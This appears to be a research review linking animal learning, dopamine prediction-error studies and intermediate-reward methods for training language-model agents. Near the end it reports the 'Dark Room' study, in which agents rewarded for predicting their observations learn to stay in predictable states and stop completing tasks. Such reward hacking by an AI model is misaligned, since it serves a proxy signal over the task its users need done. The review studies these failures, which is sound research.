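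| Average time until a signal | *T* | Predicted share of pecks on key A |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 80 seconds | 100% |
| 60 seconds | 120 seconds | 75% |
| 300 seconds | 360 seconds | 55% |

The waits after the signals are the same in every row, and only the comparison changes. After a five-minute search, either signal is good news, but after a 20-second search, a signal that means another 90 seconds is bad news. Fantino found that preference did weaken as the choice period grew longer. In 1971, Nancy Squires and Fantino multiplied each term by the rate of food on that key, so that the formula would also work when one key produced its signal more often than the other.

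Delay reduction also explains Gollub's first links. The first colour in a chain appears when the wait for food is longest, so it does not reduce the delay. The pigeon data therefore fit a learner that responds to improvement, as an actor-critic does through its TD error, better than one that gets a fixed reward from each signal.

### Reinforcer or signpost

The behavioural psychologist Timothy Shahan has argued that food signals may guide an animal to food without strengthening the actions that precede the signals. On his account, the animal produces a signal because it helps the animal get food.

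Part of the evidence concerns food itself. *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* describes an experiment by Krägeloh and colleagues in which pigeons got food in one place and could get more only by going elsewhere. The pigeons learned to switch, whereas they should have stayed if food had simply strengthened the last response. Cowie and colleagues later found similar behaviour in children. Michael Davison and William Baum reported in 2006 that pigeons' behaviour after a signal depended mainly on where the signal indicated the next food would be, whether or not the signal had been paired with food.

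These results count against the idea that a reinforcer always strengthens whatever came just before it. They are less of a problem for a value function. A TD learner that treats "just fed on the left" as a separate state would learn from reward that going right is the best action in that state.

The best evidence that signals strengthen actions comes from cases in which following the signal doesn't help the animal find food. Enquist and colleagues cite an experiment by Cronin in which pigeons chose between two keys and had to wait 60 seconds for food, with a light bridging the delay. In one version, the wrong choice immediately produced the signal that normally came just before food. The pigeons came to prefer that choice, although it never led to food. If they had used signals only as directions to food, they should have learned to avoid it.

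Researchers are similarly divided over observing responses, in which an animal works for a signal that shows whether food is coming but doesn't affect whether it comes. According to *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information*, one explanation is that information itself is rewarding, and another is that the signal for food has become a conditioned reinforcer. The problem with the second explanation is that, by the same reasoning, the signal for no food should become unpleasant and make the animal less willing to look.

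The two accounts are hard to separate because most signals both reward and guide the animal, as the open cupboard does for the dog. Sharpe and colleagues' rats pressed for a sound even though the box had no food tray. This supports the strengthening account, but the signpost account could still explain it if the rats were looking for food. Cronin's result is harder to explain that way.

### Dopamine and prediction errors

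If animals learn from TD errors, some signal in the brain should represent those errors. In 1997, Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that midbrain dopamine neurons carry this signal. Schultz had recorded these neurons in monkeys that received drops of juice. The table compares the recordings with the TD error for a reward of 1, without discounting.

| Event | TD error | Dopamine neurons |
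|---|---|---|
| Unexpected juice | 1 − 0 = 1 | Burst |
| Unexpected cue that predicts juice | 1 − 0 = 1 | Burst |
| Juice after the cue | 1 − 1 = 0 | Little or no change |
| No juice when it was due | 0 − 1 = −1 | Pause |

*Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* explains that the dopamine response moves with training from the reward to the earliest cue that predicts it, just as the errors moved along the worked chain of three states. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a more demanding test, in which monkeys performed a task of several steps. Rewards became more likely towards the end, so the discounted sum of future rewards was highest in the middle of the sequence. The monkeys' dopamine responses closely followed the corresponding TD error.

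These recordings show that dopamine activity resembles a TD error. They don't show that a burst of dopamine makes anything rewarding.

### Making a conditioned reinforcer with light

Saunders, Richard and colleagues (2018), in *Dopamine neurons create Pavlovian conditioned stimuli with circuit-defined motivational properties*, stimulated rats' dopamine neurons instead of giving the rats food. They altered the neurons so that laser light from an optical fibre would make them fire. In each session, the rats saw and heard a seven-second cue 25 times, and the laser came on for the last five seconds of each cue. The rats soon began to move when the cue appeared, usually before the laser came on. Rats that got the cue and the laser at separate times did not do this.

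The neurons also began to respond to the cue. On trials without the laser, their activity dipped when the laser was due. A single session of 25 cues without stimulation returned the response to the cue, the dip and the movement to about their starting levels. All this happened without food, so dopamine activity alone can produce the pattern in the table.

Saunders and colleagues then let the rats press a lever to produce the cue, with the laser off. Rats pressed readily if their cue had been paired with stimulation of the ventral tegmental area, a region of the midbrain. Rats stimulated in a neighbouring region, the substantia nigra, didn't, although their cue made them move vigorously. Both groups worked equally hard for the stimulation itself. In further tests, the researchers traced the effect to neurons that connect to the core of the nucleus accumbens, an area deep in the front of the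 brain.

Dopamine bursts can create a conditioned reinforcer only in some circuits, even though bursts in the other circuits act as a primary reward. A model that sends the same TD error to every circuit doesn't predict this difference.

Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) reached a different conclusion using briefer bursts of dopamine stimulation in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*. Their first experiment used blocking. A rat that has learned that cue A comes before sound X normally learns little about a new cue C presented alongside A, because A already predicts X. On trials with A and C together, they stimulated dopamine neurons for one second as X began. They later paired X with food.

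If the burst had given C a value, the rats should have pressed a lever for C more than for a control cue, but they did not. C did make them go to the food tray, so the burst had helped them learn that C leads to X.

In the second experiment, the dopamine burst came between two neutral sounds. Rats that hear such a pair many times normally respond less to the first sound once the second predicts food, apparently because they come to treat the second sound as a different event when it follows the first. The bursts produced this overlearning effect after only 12 pairings. If the bursts had added value to the first sound, the rats should have responded to it more. In the third experiment, a light came before a dopamine burst 280 times while the rats learned which combinations of cues led to food. The bursts sped up this learning, but the rats pressed no more for the light than rats without stimulation.

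These are null results, some from small groups. The third experiment had six rats with stimulation and six without, and the rats in the first experienced C with a burst only eight times. Sharpe and colleagues regard their results as compatible with those of Saunders and colleagues. They suggest that a burst between two external events leads an animal to learn how the events are connected, while longer bursts, or many bursts without an obvious external cause, can give a cue value. They compare the second case to addictive drugs. Saunders and colleagues found that one-second bursts could make a cue trigger movement, but they report the lever test only for cues paired with longer stimulation. A lever test with brief bursts and no second cue would help show whether duration or context matters more.

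Several members of Sharpe's group also switched dopamine neurons off. They taught 16 rats that a light predicted food and then played a new sound before the light. When they silenced the neurons for 2.5 seconds around the start of the light, the rats learned less about the sound.

This could mean that the burst at the light is a prediction error, which the rat uses to learn about the sound that came before the light. The burst could also be the rat's forecast of food, in which case silencing it would also prevent the rat from learning about the sound. The experimenters used blocking to distinguish these possibilities. If the burst carried the forecast, silencing it would make the food surprising again, and the rats would learn more than usual about other sounds that accompanied the light. They didn't, so the burst behaves like a prediction error.

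This is good evidence for the step that moves learning back along a chain. But the experimenters measured visits to the food tray, not whether the animals would work for the sound, so an expectation of food may have moved back instead of value.

### Learning backwards from the reward

A TD learner works forwards, asking how much reward follows a cue. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed that animals look back from a reward and ask what came before it. Their model, called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), measures whether a cue comes before reward more often than chance would predict. It then turns this into a forecast with Bayes' rule:

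$$P(\text{reward} \mid \text{cue}) = \frac{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{reward})\,P(\text{reward})}{P(\text{cue})}$$

In this model, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning. This has the practical advantage of giving the animal less to track, because rewards are rarer than cues.

The two theories usually make similar predictions about dopamine. Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests in which the predictions differed, and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of mice. In the simplest test, mice that had never been in an experiment got drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. TD learning predicts that the dopamine response should be largest for the first drops, when they are least expected, and then shrink slightly, but the response grew in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so slowness in learning that sugar is good doesn't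 explain the growth.

Several other tests used a sound that came before sugar water:

| Change | TD prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and reward paired for the first time | Dopamine response and licking develop together | The dopamine response developed well before licking |
| Wait for the reward extended from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to the sound falls through discounting | No significant change |
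| Reward stopped | Response falls to zero as licking stops | Response stayed positive long after licking had stopped |

All of these results agreed with ANCCR. But the TD predictions depend on assumptions about which states the mouse distinguishes, and those assumptions became the main point of dispute.

The disagreement is clearest when an animal gets additional rewards between cues. Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies*, gave rats two cues for two different foods and also delivered one of the foods at other times. The rats became less likely to approach after that food's cue. Jeong and colleagues found that the dopamine response to a cue also fell when they added unpredictable rewards, and fell faster than when they stopped the reward altogether. A TD model that covers only the time between cue and reward predicts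 no change from the added rewards, because reward still follows the cue as reliably as before.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, added a control. Their mice learned that water followed odour A 75% of the time. One group then got extra water without warning. Another got the same amount of extra water, but always after a different odour. The chance of water without odour A rose from 0 to 50% in both groups, and the share of rewards that came after odour A fell equally in both.

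The groups nevertheless behaved differently. Mice in the first group licked less after odour A, and their dopamine response to it fell substantially. In the second group, licking didn't change and the dopamine response fell only a little. ANCCR doesn't explain this difference.

A TD model can explain why unannounced water reduces the response to odour A if it also gives a value to the time between trials. The error when the odour appears is the value after the odour minus the value of waiting. Suppose these are 0.7 and 0.1, which gives a response of 0.6. If unannounced water raises the value of waiting to 0.4, the response falls to 0.3, although the odour is as good a predictor as before. Delay reduction works in the same way, since a signal is a weaker reinforcer when food was already close.

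A TD model's predictions here depend heavily on which states it uses. A model whose states track the exact time since the last trial wrongly predicts the same fall in both groups. TD learning is harder to refute as a result, because a researcher can often find some set of states that fits the data. Qian and colleagues partly answer this objection by training neural networks with TD learning. The networks developed states much like those in the best model, without anyone designing them. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary on the experiment, concludes that it reaffirms the TD account. The experiment is strong evidence about extra rewards, but it doesn't address the growing response to unannounced sugar water.

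Extinction is still hard to explain with any account that has a single stored value. If a cue's value fell to zero, the animal would have to learn it again from scratch. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, confirm that presenting a cue without its outcome suppresses behaviour but leaves the memory intact, so the behaviour returns quickly when the outcome does. Qian and colleagues' mice also resumed licking soon after the water came back. The retrospective account suggests that giving the reward without the cue could weaken the memory, because looking back from the reward would no longer lead to the cue. Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues report erasing such memories through retrospective learning that depends on dopamine.

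### Many discount factors

The TD models above use one discount factor for the whole brain, but in 2025 two groups found that dopamine neurons differ in how they respond to delayed rewards. Paul Masset and colleagues recorded single neurons in mice and found that some responded much less to a cue for a distant reward than to one for a near reward, while others responded almost equally to both. Neurons' discount factors were correlated across tasks, so a neuron's discount factor seems to be partly a property of the cell. Margarida Sousa and colleagues found that the neurons varied in their sensitivity to both the time and size of rewards.

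This variety gives the brain information that a single value lacks. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away has a value of 0.35, the same as a reward of 0.35 now. With γ = 0.99, the distant reward has a value of 0.90, while the immediate one still has a value of 0.35. A brain that has both values can tell a large distant reward from a small immediate one. No single discount factor is best for every part of a long chain, so the brain could also use different horizons for different parts. The recordings show that this information is available, but they do not show that animals use it to learn longer chains.

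### When the food loses its worth

Outcome devaluation tests whether an animal relies on stored values or works out the consequences of its actions. Suppose someone in the hall gives the dog a biscuit that makes it ill. A dog that plans would expect the route through the kitchen to lead to the same unpleasant biscuit, so it would stay where it is. A dog that relies on stored values would still walk to the cupboard and pull the rope, because the learned values of the closed and open cupboard haven't changed. It would have to repeat the chain several times before the learned value of the hall fell too.

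Rats that work for a food signal often behave like the chaining dog. Sharpe and colleagues cite experiments in which rats learned that a signal predicted food and then became ill after eating that food. The rats still learned to press a lever for the signal, so the signal's value evidently didn't depend on recalculating what the food was worth.

Other behaviour changes as soon as the food is devalued. In sensory preconditioning, devaluing the food normally stops rats from going to the tray when they hear the first sound, even though they have never experienced that sound with the devalued food. A stored value couldn't change without that experience. Sharpe and colleagues also cite evidence that animals sometimes work for a signal because of the particular outcome it predicts, so conditioned reinforcement doesn't always depend on stored value alone.

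Dopamine responses can change quickly too. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, animals had unlimited food for 30 minutes. Their dopamine response to a cue for food pellets fell immediately, before they could learn anything new about the cue, while their response to the pellets did not change. The drop is hard to explain if the cue's value changes only through experience of what follows it. However, the response to the cue also fell when the animals had eaten ordinary chow instead of the pellets. Part of the drop may therefore come from a general loss of hunger, which could reduce all learned values together without any planning.

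### Apes, ravens and planning

Apes and ravens have passed tests that seem to require planning. In a 2006 study by Mulcahy and Call, bonobos and orangutans chose a tool, left the room and came back an hour or more later to use it. In 2017, Kabadayi and Osvath reported that ravens chose a stone that worked a feeding device, or a bottle cap they could exchange for food, and used it 15 minutes or even 17 hours later. The ravens often chose these objects over a small piece of food they could have eaten at once.

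Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, asked whether chaining could produce the same choices. He simulated 500 subjects for each experiment, with both learning rates at 0.2, β = 1, and rewards of 6 for the good food and 2 for the small piece. The simulated animals went through roughly the same training and tests as the real ones, with one useful object and three useless ones.

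The simulated animals chose the useful object well above chance. During training, the object had repeatedly led to food, so it had become a conditioned reinforcer before the first test. Correct choices also continued to earn food during most of the tests, which kept the object's value high. The delays had little effect because the model, like a trained animal, retains learned values overnight. When Lind removed the learned value *w*, the simulated animals never learned to prefer the tool, and the simulated ravens increasingly took the small piece of food.

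The simulations also reproduced some differences between the experiments. The ravens, which had more training than the apes and had also learned that the other objects were useless, did better in both the experiments and the simulations. Performance was almost perfect in the one raven experiment without a delay. In the others, the raven had to pick up the object before the delay, without getting food, and then use it afterwards, so only every second choice of the object brought food.

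The model fit other results poorly. The ravens did better with the stone than it predicted. They had a minimum of eight training trials with the stone, compared with 35 for the bottle cap. With a learning rate of 0.2 and no mistakes, an object two actions away from food reaches only about half its final value after eight trials, but nearly all of it after 35. Lind suggests that the ravens' long experience with people and objects helped them, whereas the simulations started with no previous knowledge. The ravens may also have understood something about the stone that the model leaves out. In the last ape experiment, two new apes returned with the right tool on only 2 of 16 trials, fewer than the model predicted, though Lind considers that result hard to interpret.

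A model can fit the animals' results even if the animals learn in a different way. Lind didn't know the animals' starting preferences and had to assume how much the ravens had learned about the useless objects, so he says that exact quantitative comparisons are difficult. An animal that plans would also choose the useful tool, so success on these tests fits both planning and associative learning. Lind concludes only that one cannot rule out associative learning as a full explanation of the two studies. He also says that the model does not yet cover food-storing birds, which may have specialised memories and inborn tendencies.

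The simulations show that choosing an object for later use is not enough to demonstrate planning. Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as making decisions about a future the animal can't currently perceive, in areas where it has no inborn tendency to do so. Lind's simulated ravens meet that definition, although they can't imagine any future. He recommends testing animals without rewards during the test, as devaluation experiments do. A raven that had learned that the food in the device was no longer worth having would still pick the stone on the first trial if it relied on a stored value, but not if it was planning.

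## Intermediate rewards and value signals in language-model agents

A language-model agent works in turns. In each turn it writes some text, usually calls a tool such as a search engine or a calendar app, and reads the result. A task can take dozens of turns, but in standard training the only reward comes after the last turn. The agent therefore has the same credit-assignment problem as the dog, over a much longer sequence of actions, and researchers have begun to add rewards for earlier steps.

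### One reward for the whole attempt

The standard method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It has no critic. The agent makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt *i* gets a reward *R*, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training program then compares the attempts:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R) + \epsilon}$$

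Here std is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Every action in an attempt gets the same advantage *A*, so they all become more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if it is negative. Without a value function, value errors can't build up along the chain, but the agent also learns nothing about individual turns.

*ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a phone task. The user wants the wake-up alarm moved to 06:00 and the two other alarms, Gym and Work, switched off. In attempt A, the agent reads the list of alarms and declares the task complete. In attempt B, it changes the time and switches off Gym but leaves Work on. In attempt C, it makes all three changes. The rewards are 0, 0 and 1, which give advantages of −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15.

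GRPO therefore discourages the two useful actions in B as strongly as the empty attempt A. In C, it gives reading the list the same credit as switching off an alarm. If the group had contained only A and B, every advantage would have been zero, so the agent would have learned nothing.

According to *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL* (2025), the prevailing explanation for GRPO's poor results on long tasks is that rewarding a successful attempt also reinforces the mistakes in it. In the same way, when a dog barks in the hall before fetching a biscuit, the biscuit also reinforces the barking. Useless actions occur in failed attempts too, so their credit should eventually even out, but this takes many attempts when each contains dozens of actions.

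### Rerunning the acceptance checks

In tasks like the alarm example, a program decides whether the agent has succeeded by running a set of checks, such as whether the wake-up alarm is set to 06:00. Ma and colleagues' method, published in September 2026, reruns these checks after every turn. Progress Φ is the fraction of checks passed, and the reward for turn *t* is the change in progress multiplied by a constant *c*, which they set to 0.5:

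$$r_t = c\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1})$$

A turn that passes a new check earns a reward, a turn that undoes earlier work loses one, and a turn that only reads information gets zero.

The method uses these rewards in two comparisons. It first adds up each attempt's rewards, including the reward for success, and compares the totals as GRPO does. It then gives each turn its own return, which is the sum of the rewards from that turn on, and subtracts the average return of all turns in the group. The two results together are the turn's credit. For the alarm task, they come to:

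| Attempt | Turn | Checks passed afterwards | Return from this turn on | GRPO credit | ProCredit credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Read the list | 0 of 3 | 0 | −0.58 | −1.44 |
| A | Declare completion | 0 of 3 | 0 | −0.58 | −1.44 |
| B | Read the list | 0 of 3 | 0.33 | −0.58 | −0.69 |
| B | Change the time | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −0.58 | −0.69 |
| B | Switch off Gym | 2 of 3 | 0.17 | −0.58 | −0.85 |
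| B | Declare completion | 2 of 3 | 0 | −0.58 | −1.02 |
| C | Read the list | 0 of 3 | 1.50 | 1.15 | 1.96 |
| C | Change the time | 1 of 3 | 1.50 | 1.15 | 1.96 |
| C | Switch off Gym | 2 of 3 | 1.33 | 1.15 | 1.80 |
| C | Switch off Work | 3 of 3 | 1.17 | 1.15 | 1.63 |
| C | Declare completion | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.46 |

Attempt B now does better than A, and its worst turn is when the agent stopped too early. The useful turns in B still get negative credit because C did much better. In a group of only A and B, changing the time would get a credit of about +0.90, whereas GRPO would give it zero.

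Reading the list gets the same credit as the change that follows. This is fair if the agent needed the list, but a pointless query in the same position would get just as much credit. The method identifies which turns made progress, but not which earlier turns made that progress possible.

Passing a check rewards the agent partway through a task, as a conditioned reinforcer would, but the value of passing doesn't have to be learned. The training program reads progress directly from the environment, so the signal can't drift as a learned estimate can. However, it covers only the progress that someone thought to write a check for.

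### Results on AppWorld

Ma and colleagues trained three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. They tested the agents on 168 tasks with apps from training and on 417 tasks that included unfamiliar apps. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs. "Final progress" is a version of GRPO that adds the progress at the end of an attempt to its score but gives every turn the same credit.

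| Model size (parameters) | GRPO, familiar apps | Final progress, familiar apps | ProCredit, familiar apps | GRPO, harder set | Final progress, harder set | ProCredit, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 66.3 | 65.4 | 71.5 | 46.5 | 47.8 | 53.0 |
| 9 billion | 72.8 | 74.8 | 78.2 | 60.8 | 62.2 | 63.9 |
| 35 billion | 75.0 | 76.4 | 78.7 | 66.7 | 65.1 | 68.1 |

Adding final progress to the score did not consistently improve on GRPO. ProCredit scores each attempt the same way and differs only in crediting progress to the turn in which it happened, so most of its gain must come from this timing.

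ProCredit's advantage shrinks in larger models. On familiar apps, it beat the best of four methods that use only the final outcome by 4.1 points with the smallest model, 1.2 with the middle one and 0.2 with the largest. The last figure is well within the variation between training runs. Ma and colleagues think this is because larger models fail less often, so rewarding partial progress helps them less. During training, in 55% of the smallest model's groups where every attempt failed, some attempts got further than others, compared with 39% for the middle model. They expect larger models to benefit more on harder tasks, but they haven't tested this.

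In a second environment, ToolSandbox, ProCredit scored between 2.4 and 3.6 points higher than GRPO at the three sizes. This is weaker evidence because the test had only 21 tasks.

The method requires enough checks and a program that can inspect the environment partway through a task. If a task has only one check, or all its checks pass on the last turn, every turn in an attempt gets the same credit, as in GRPO.

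### Discounting and the length of an attempt

ProCredit doesn't discount future rewards (γ = 1). When Ma and colleagues set γ to 0.95 for the turn returns, the three models completed 68.5%, 68.2% and 65.1% of the tasks with familiar apps, about 3, 10 and 13 percentage points less than with γ = 1. For the two larger models, this drop was bigger than the difference between ProCredit and GRPO.

Discounting did harm because it favours short attempts. With γ = 0.95, each extra turn before a reward cuts the credit that earlier turns get from it by 5%. The reward for success is worth 0.42 on the first turn of an 18-turn attempt and only 0.23 on the first turn of a 30-turn attempt. The reduction is the same whether the agent wasted the extra turns or needed them.

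In the training data, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of the groups where every attempt succeeded. When Ma and colleagues recalculated the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1, that share fell to between 5% and 16%.

Discounting taught the agents to take fewer turns. On the hardest tasks, it cut the 9-billion-parameter agent's average from 31 turns to 24, but also cut its success rate from 19.4% to 9.8%. On easy tasks, the agent's success rate fell by about 7 points. When Ma and colleagues discounted only in groups where every attempt had succeeded, the two larger models lost about 4 points each and the smallest lost nothing. Much of the loss therefore came from discounting in groups with failures.

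In the small grid worlds that Samiei and colleagues tested, by contrast, a γ of 1 was never among the best choices. AppWorld differs in that attempts stop after at most 50 turns, so undiscounted returns stay small. ProCredit also doesn't bootstrap, so false values can't persist in loops. Ma and colleagues tested only two values of γ. A γ of 0.999 would reduce a reward 30 turns away by only 3% and might do little harm.

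### Measuring progress with a frozen model

An agent that searches for the answer to a question changes nothing in its environment, so there are no intermediate checks to rerun. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, July 2026) instead measures progress with a frozen copy of the language model from before training. After each tool call, the training program gives this copy the transcript so far and calculates the probability that the copy assigns to the known correct answer.

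Let ℓ be the average log-probability of each piece of the correct answer after *k* tool calls. It is zero if the answer is certain and negative otherwise. The remaining gap is *d* = −ℓ + 0.1, where the 0.1 keeps the gap above zero. The value of the transcript, and the credit for the next tool call, which is the change in that value, are

$$V(S_k) = \log(d_0/d_k), \qquad \delta_k = \log(d_k/d_{k+1})$$

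The credit is a temporal-difference (TD) error with discount factor γ = 1 and no intermediate reward from the environment. Halving the gap gives a credit of 0.69, whether the gap falls from 4 to 2 or from 0.4 to 0.2. A fall from 5.1 to 5.0 gives only 0.02.

A search often earns nothing by itself, because the answer only becomes probable once the agent opens one of the pages it found. Tao and colleagues therefore credit each turn with a weighted average of its own δ and those of the next two turns, with weights of about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26. If a search has a δ of 0 and opening the page has a δ of 0.69, the search gets a credit of about 0.23. The last few turns' credit also includes a share of the GRPO advantage. The method then multiplies each turn's credit by 0.2 and adds it to that advantage.

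On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of long searches through a fixed collection of documents, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 7.2% before training, 30.0% after training with GRPO and 35.6% after training with TRACE. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 8.4%, 36.4% and 42.6%. Averaged over this test and three on the open web, TRACE beat GRPO by 4.5 points with the smaller model and 5.6 points with the larger one. All the agents in this comparison had the same training data and tools.

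Performance depends a good deal on how credit is calculated and spread across turns. The smaller model scored 32.4% on BrowseComp-Plus when credit was the plain change in log-probability, compared with 35.5% when it was the logarithm of the ratio. Spreading credit over too many turns lowered the score to 28.9%, below GRPO. Tao and colleagues ran each variation once, so small differences may be due to chance.

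The frozen model scores every transcript directly against the correct answer, so an error in one turn's score doesn't spread to earlier turns, as it can with a TD-trained critic. But the score is only a proxy for progress. A page that mentions the right name in an unrelated context could raise the answer's probability without giving the agent any reason to choose it. Tao and colleagues also doubt that the method would work for long or open-ended outputs. A programming task, for example, may have many correct solutions, and progress towards one may not make another more probable.

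### When there is no correct answer to compare with

*Self-Induced Outcome Potential* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, May 2026) goes further by replacing the correct answer with the agent's own answers. The agent attempts a question several times, and a separate language model groups final answers that mean the same thing. Each group gets a weight *q* based on its share of the attempts and on how well the retrieved documents support it.

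For example, suppose five of eight attempts produce the answer "Lyon" and three produce "Paris", giving shares of 0.625 and 0.375. If the documents support Paris more strongly, the correction might multiply its share by 2.2 and Lyon's by 1.2. After rescaling, Paris would have a weight of about 0.52 and overtake the majority answer. The correction won't help if the documents are misleading.

If an attempt ends in answer group *g*, the potential after turn *t* is

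$$\Phi_t = q(g)\,\log p(g \mid \text{transcript up to turn } t)$$

where *p* is the current model's estimated probability of a few sample answers from the group. Each turn is worth the change in Φ, and the final turn also earns a reward based on *q*. The method normalises these rewards within the group of attempts and passes later ones back to earlier turns.

The table gives the average percentage of exactly correct answers on seven question-answering tests.

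| Reward | Needs correct answers? | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, correct final answer | Yes | 37.1 | 38.8 |
| Increase in the correct answer's probability at each turn | Yes | 36.9 | 40.1 |
| Agreement with the majority answer | No | 34.4 | 37.4 |
| Share of attempts with the same answer | No | 35.3 | 37.7 |
| Self-Induced Outcome Potential | No | 36.0 | 38.8 |

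Without using any correct answers, the method came close to GRPO, but it beat the next-best method that also used none by only about one point. Results on individual tests were mixed. On one test that requires combining facts from several documents, the smaller model scored 6.6 points higher than the row above it in the table, while on another such test the larger model scored 4.4 points lower.

When Hu and colleagues kept the turn rewards but gave every turn in an attempt the same credit, the smaller model's average fell from 36.0% to 35.1%. This drop is in the same direction as the AppWorld result but much smaller.

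### Which rewards keep the shaping guarantee

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged if the potential is a fixed function of the state and is zero where an attempt ends, and if the shaping rewards count towards the agent's full return. None of these three methods meets all the conditions.

ProCredit's potential is fixed because the checks don't depend on the agent. Ma and colleagues deliberately didn't set it to zero at the end of an attempt. Doing so would cancel all the progress rewards on the last turn, and the scores in a group where every attempt failed would again be equal.

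They prove a weaker guarantee instead. A success always scores at least 1 more than a failure, and if some policy can complete the task every time, the policies that maximise the score are exactly those that always succeed. If no policy can do this, the agent may give up some chance of success for more partial progress. For example, one policy might succeed half the time and otherwise achieve nothing, while another succeeds 40% of the time and otherwise passes 90% of the checks. With *c* = 0.5, their average scores are 0.75 and 0.87, so training would favour the policy that succeeds less often.

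TRACE's single-turn credit also comes from a fixed potential, because the reference model stays frozen and the correct answer doesn't change, so an agent can't increase the total by adding redundant searches. But this potential isn't zero at the end either, and each turn gets credit for changes over only three turns instead of the full return. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over turns and adding the outcome at the end prevent exact cancellation. They rely on the reward for a correct final answer to keep the agent working toward that answer.

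Self-Induced Outcome Potential is a potential in a much weaker sense. The rewards within one attempt cancel as they should, but Φ depends on the current model and on an answer that the agent hasn't yet given. Two attempts can therefore have different potentials at the same state. The starting potential, which must be the same for every policy for the theorem to apply, depends on the final answer. For example, an answer with *q* = 0.25 whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.9 receives a total of about 1.1 from the turn rewards, while an answer with *q* = 0.75 that rises from 0.5 to 0.9 receives only 0.4. The reward for the final answer favors the second answer, but it isn't guaranteed to be large enough to offset this difference.

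### An agent rewarded for its own predictions

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested a reward that fails badly. At each step, the agent predicts what it will observe next, including its location and whether it will see any objects. A program compares the prediction with the actual observation and scores its accuracy, Φ, between 0 and 1. The extra reward is 0.1 times the change in Φ since the previous step.

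This reward looks harmless because the changes add up to at most 0.1 over a whole attempt, while completing the task earns 10. The table shows success rates on 140 games, each limited to 50 steps, in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks.

| Model size (parameters) | GRPO alone | GRPO with the prediction reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 17.9% | 0% |
| 4 billion | 42.9% | 0.7% |
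| 8 billion | 45.0% | 0% |

The agents learned to predict perfectly and stopped completing tasks. The two larger agents improved for the first 20 to 25 training steps before declining. Wang's title refers to the old puzzle of why an agent that tries to avoid surprise wouldn't simply stay in a dark room where nothing happens.

The cause is the division by the standard deviation. When every attempt in a group fails, the task reward is the same for all of them, and the differences come mainly from the prediction reward. If *s* is the change in accuracy and λ is its coefficient, the advantage becomes

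$$\frac{\lambda\,(s_i - \bar{s})}{\lambda\,\sigma_s + \epsilon} \approx \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}$$

so the coefficient cancels. In Wang's set-up, the program pools the individual steps of all four attempts, up to 200 in total. If their prediction rewards have a standard deviation of 0.02, a step that earns 0.1 more than average gets an advantage of 5. Cutting the coefficient to a tenth divides both numbers by ten and leaves the advantage at 5.

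Rewards for changes in accuracy cancel out over an attempt, but this doesn't help because each step gets credit only for its own reward. If accuracy rises at one step and falls by the same amount at the next, the program strengthens the first action and weakens the second, although their rewards sum to zero. The agent drifts towards familiar situations that are easy to predict and completes fewer tasks. This produces more groups in which every attempt fails, and in those groups the prediction reward dominates again.

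Wang tested this explanation by changing one part of the training at a time. The figures are average success rates late in training for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 49.5% |
| With the prediction reward | 1.0% |
| With the prediction reward at a tenth of the size | 1.0% |
| With the prediction reward, without dividing by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
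| No prediction reward, without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.6% |
| With the prediction reward, ignoring all-failure groups | 39.6% |
| With random rewards that vary as much as the prediction reward | 23.4% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the prediction reward then added nothing. Random rewards greatly reduced success, but not to zero, which suggests that a full collapse also requires a reward the agent can control. Once an agent had collapsed, removing the division no longer helped.

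Wang also trained the model directly to write the correct description of the next observation, without using these predictions as a reward. Success rose to 69.3% in the first run, but training on shuffled descriptions gave 76.0%, and training on random words in the same format gave 73.4%. The extra training evidently helped for some reason other than teaching the model how the environment works. For the 8-billion-parameter model, success fell to zero in two of three runs with the correct descriptions.

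Many variations had only one run, and all the main experiments used one family of models and one kind of prediction. The collapse itself is well supported by eleven runs across different model sizes, coefficients and group sizes. The prediction reward also reduced success to about 1% or less on both versions of WebShop, the simulated shop, where GRPO reached 60% and 29%.

ProCredit also divides attempt scores by their standard deviation, so the size of *c* cancels there too when every attempt fails. Ma and colleagues cite Wang's result but expect their reward to be safer, because an agent can raise its prediction accuracy by going somewhere predictable, whereas it can pass more checks only by changing the environment. ProCredit also doesn't divide by the standard deviation when it compares single turns. These differences make the same collapse unlikely, as long as passing a check reflects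 real progress on the task.

### Value signals inside a language model

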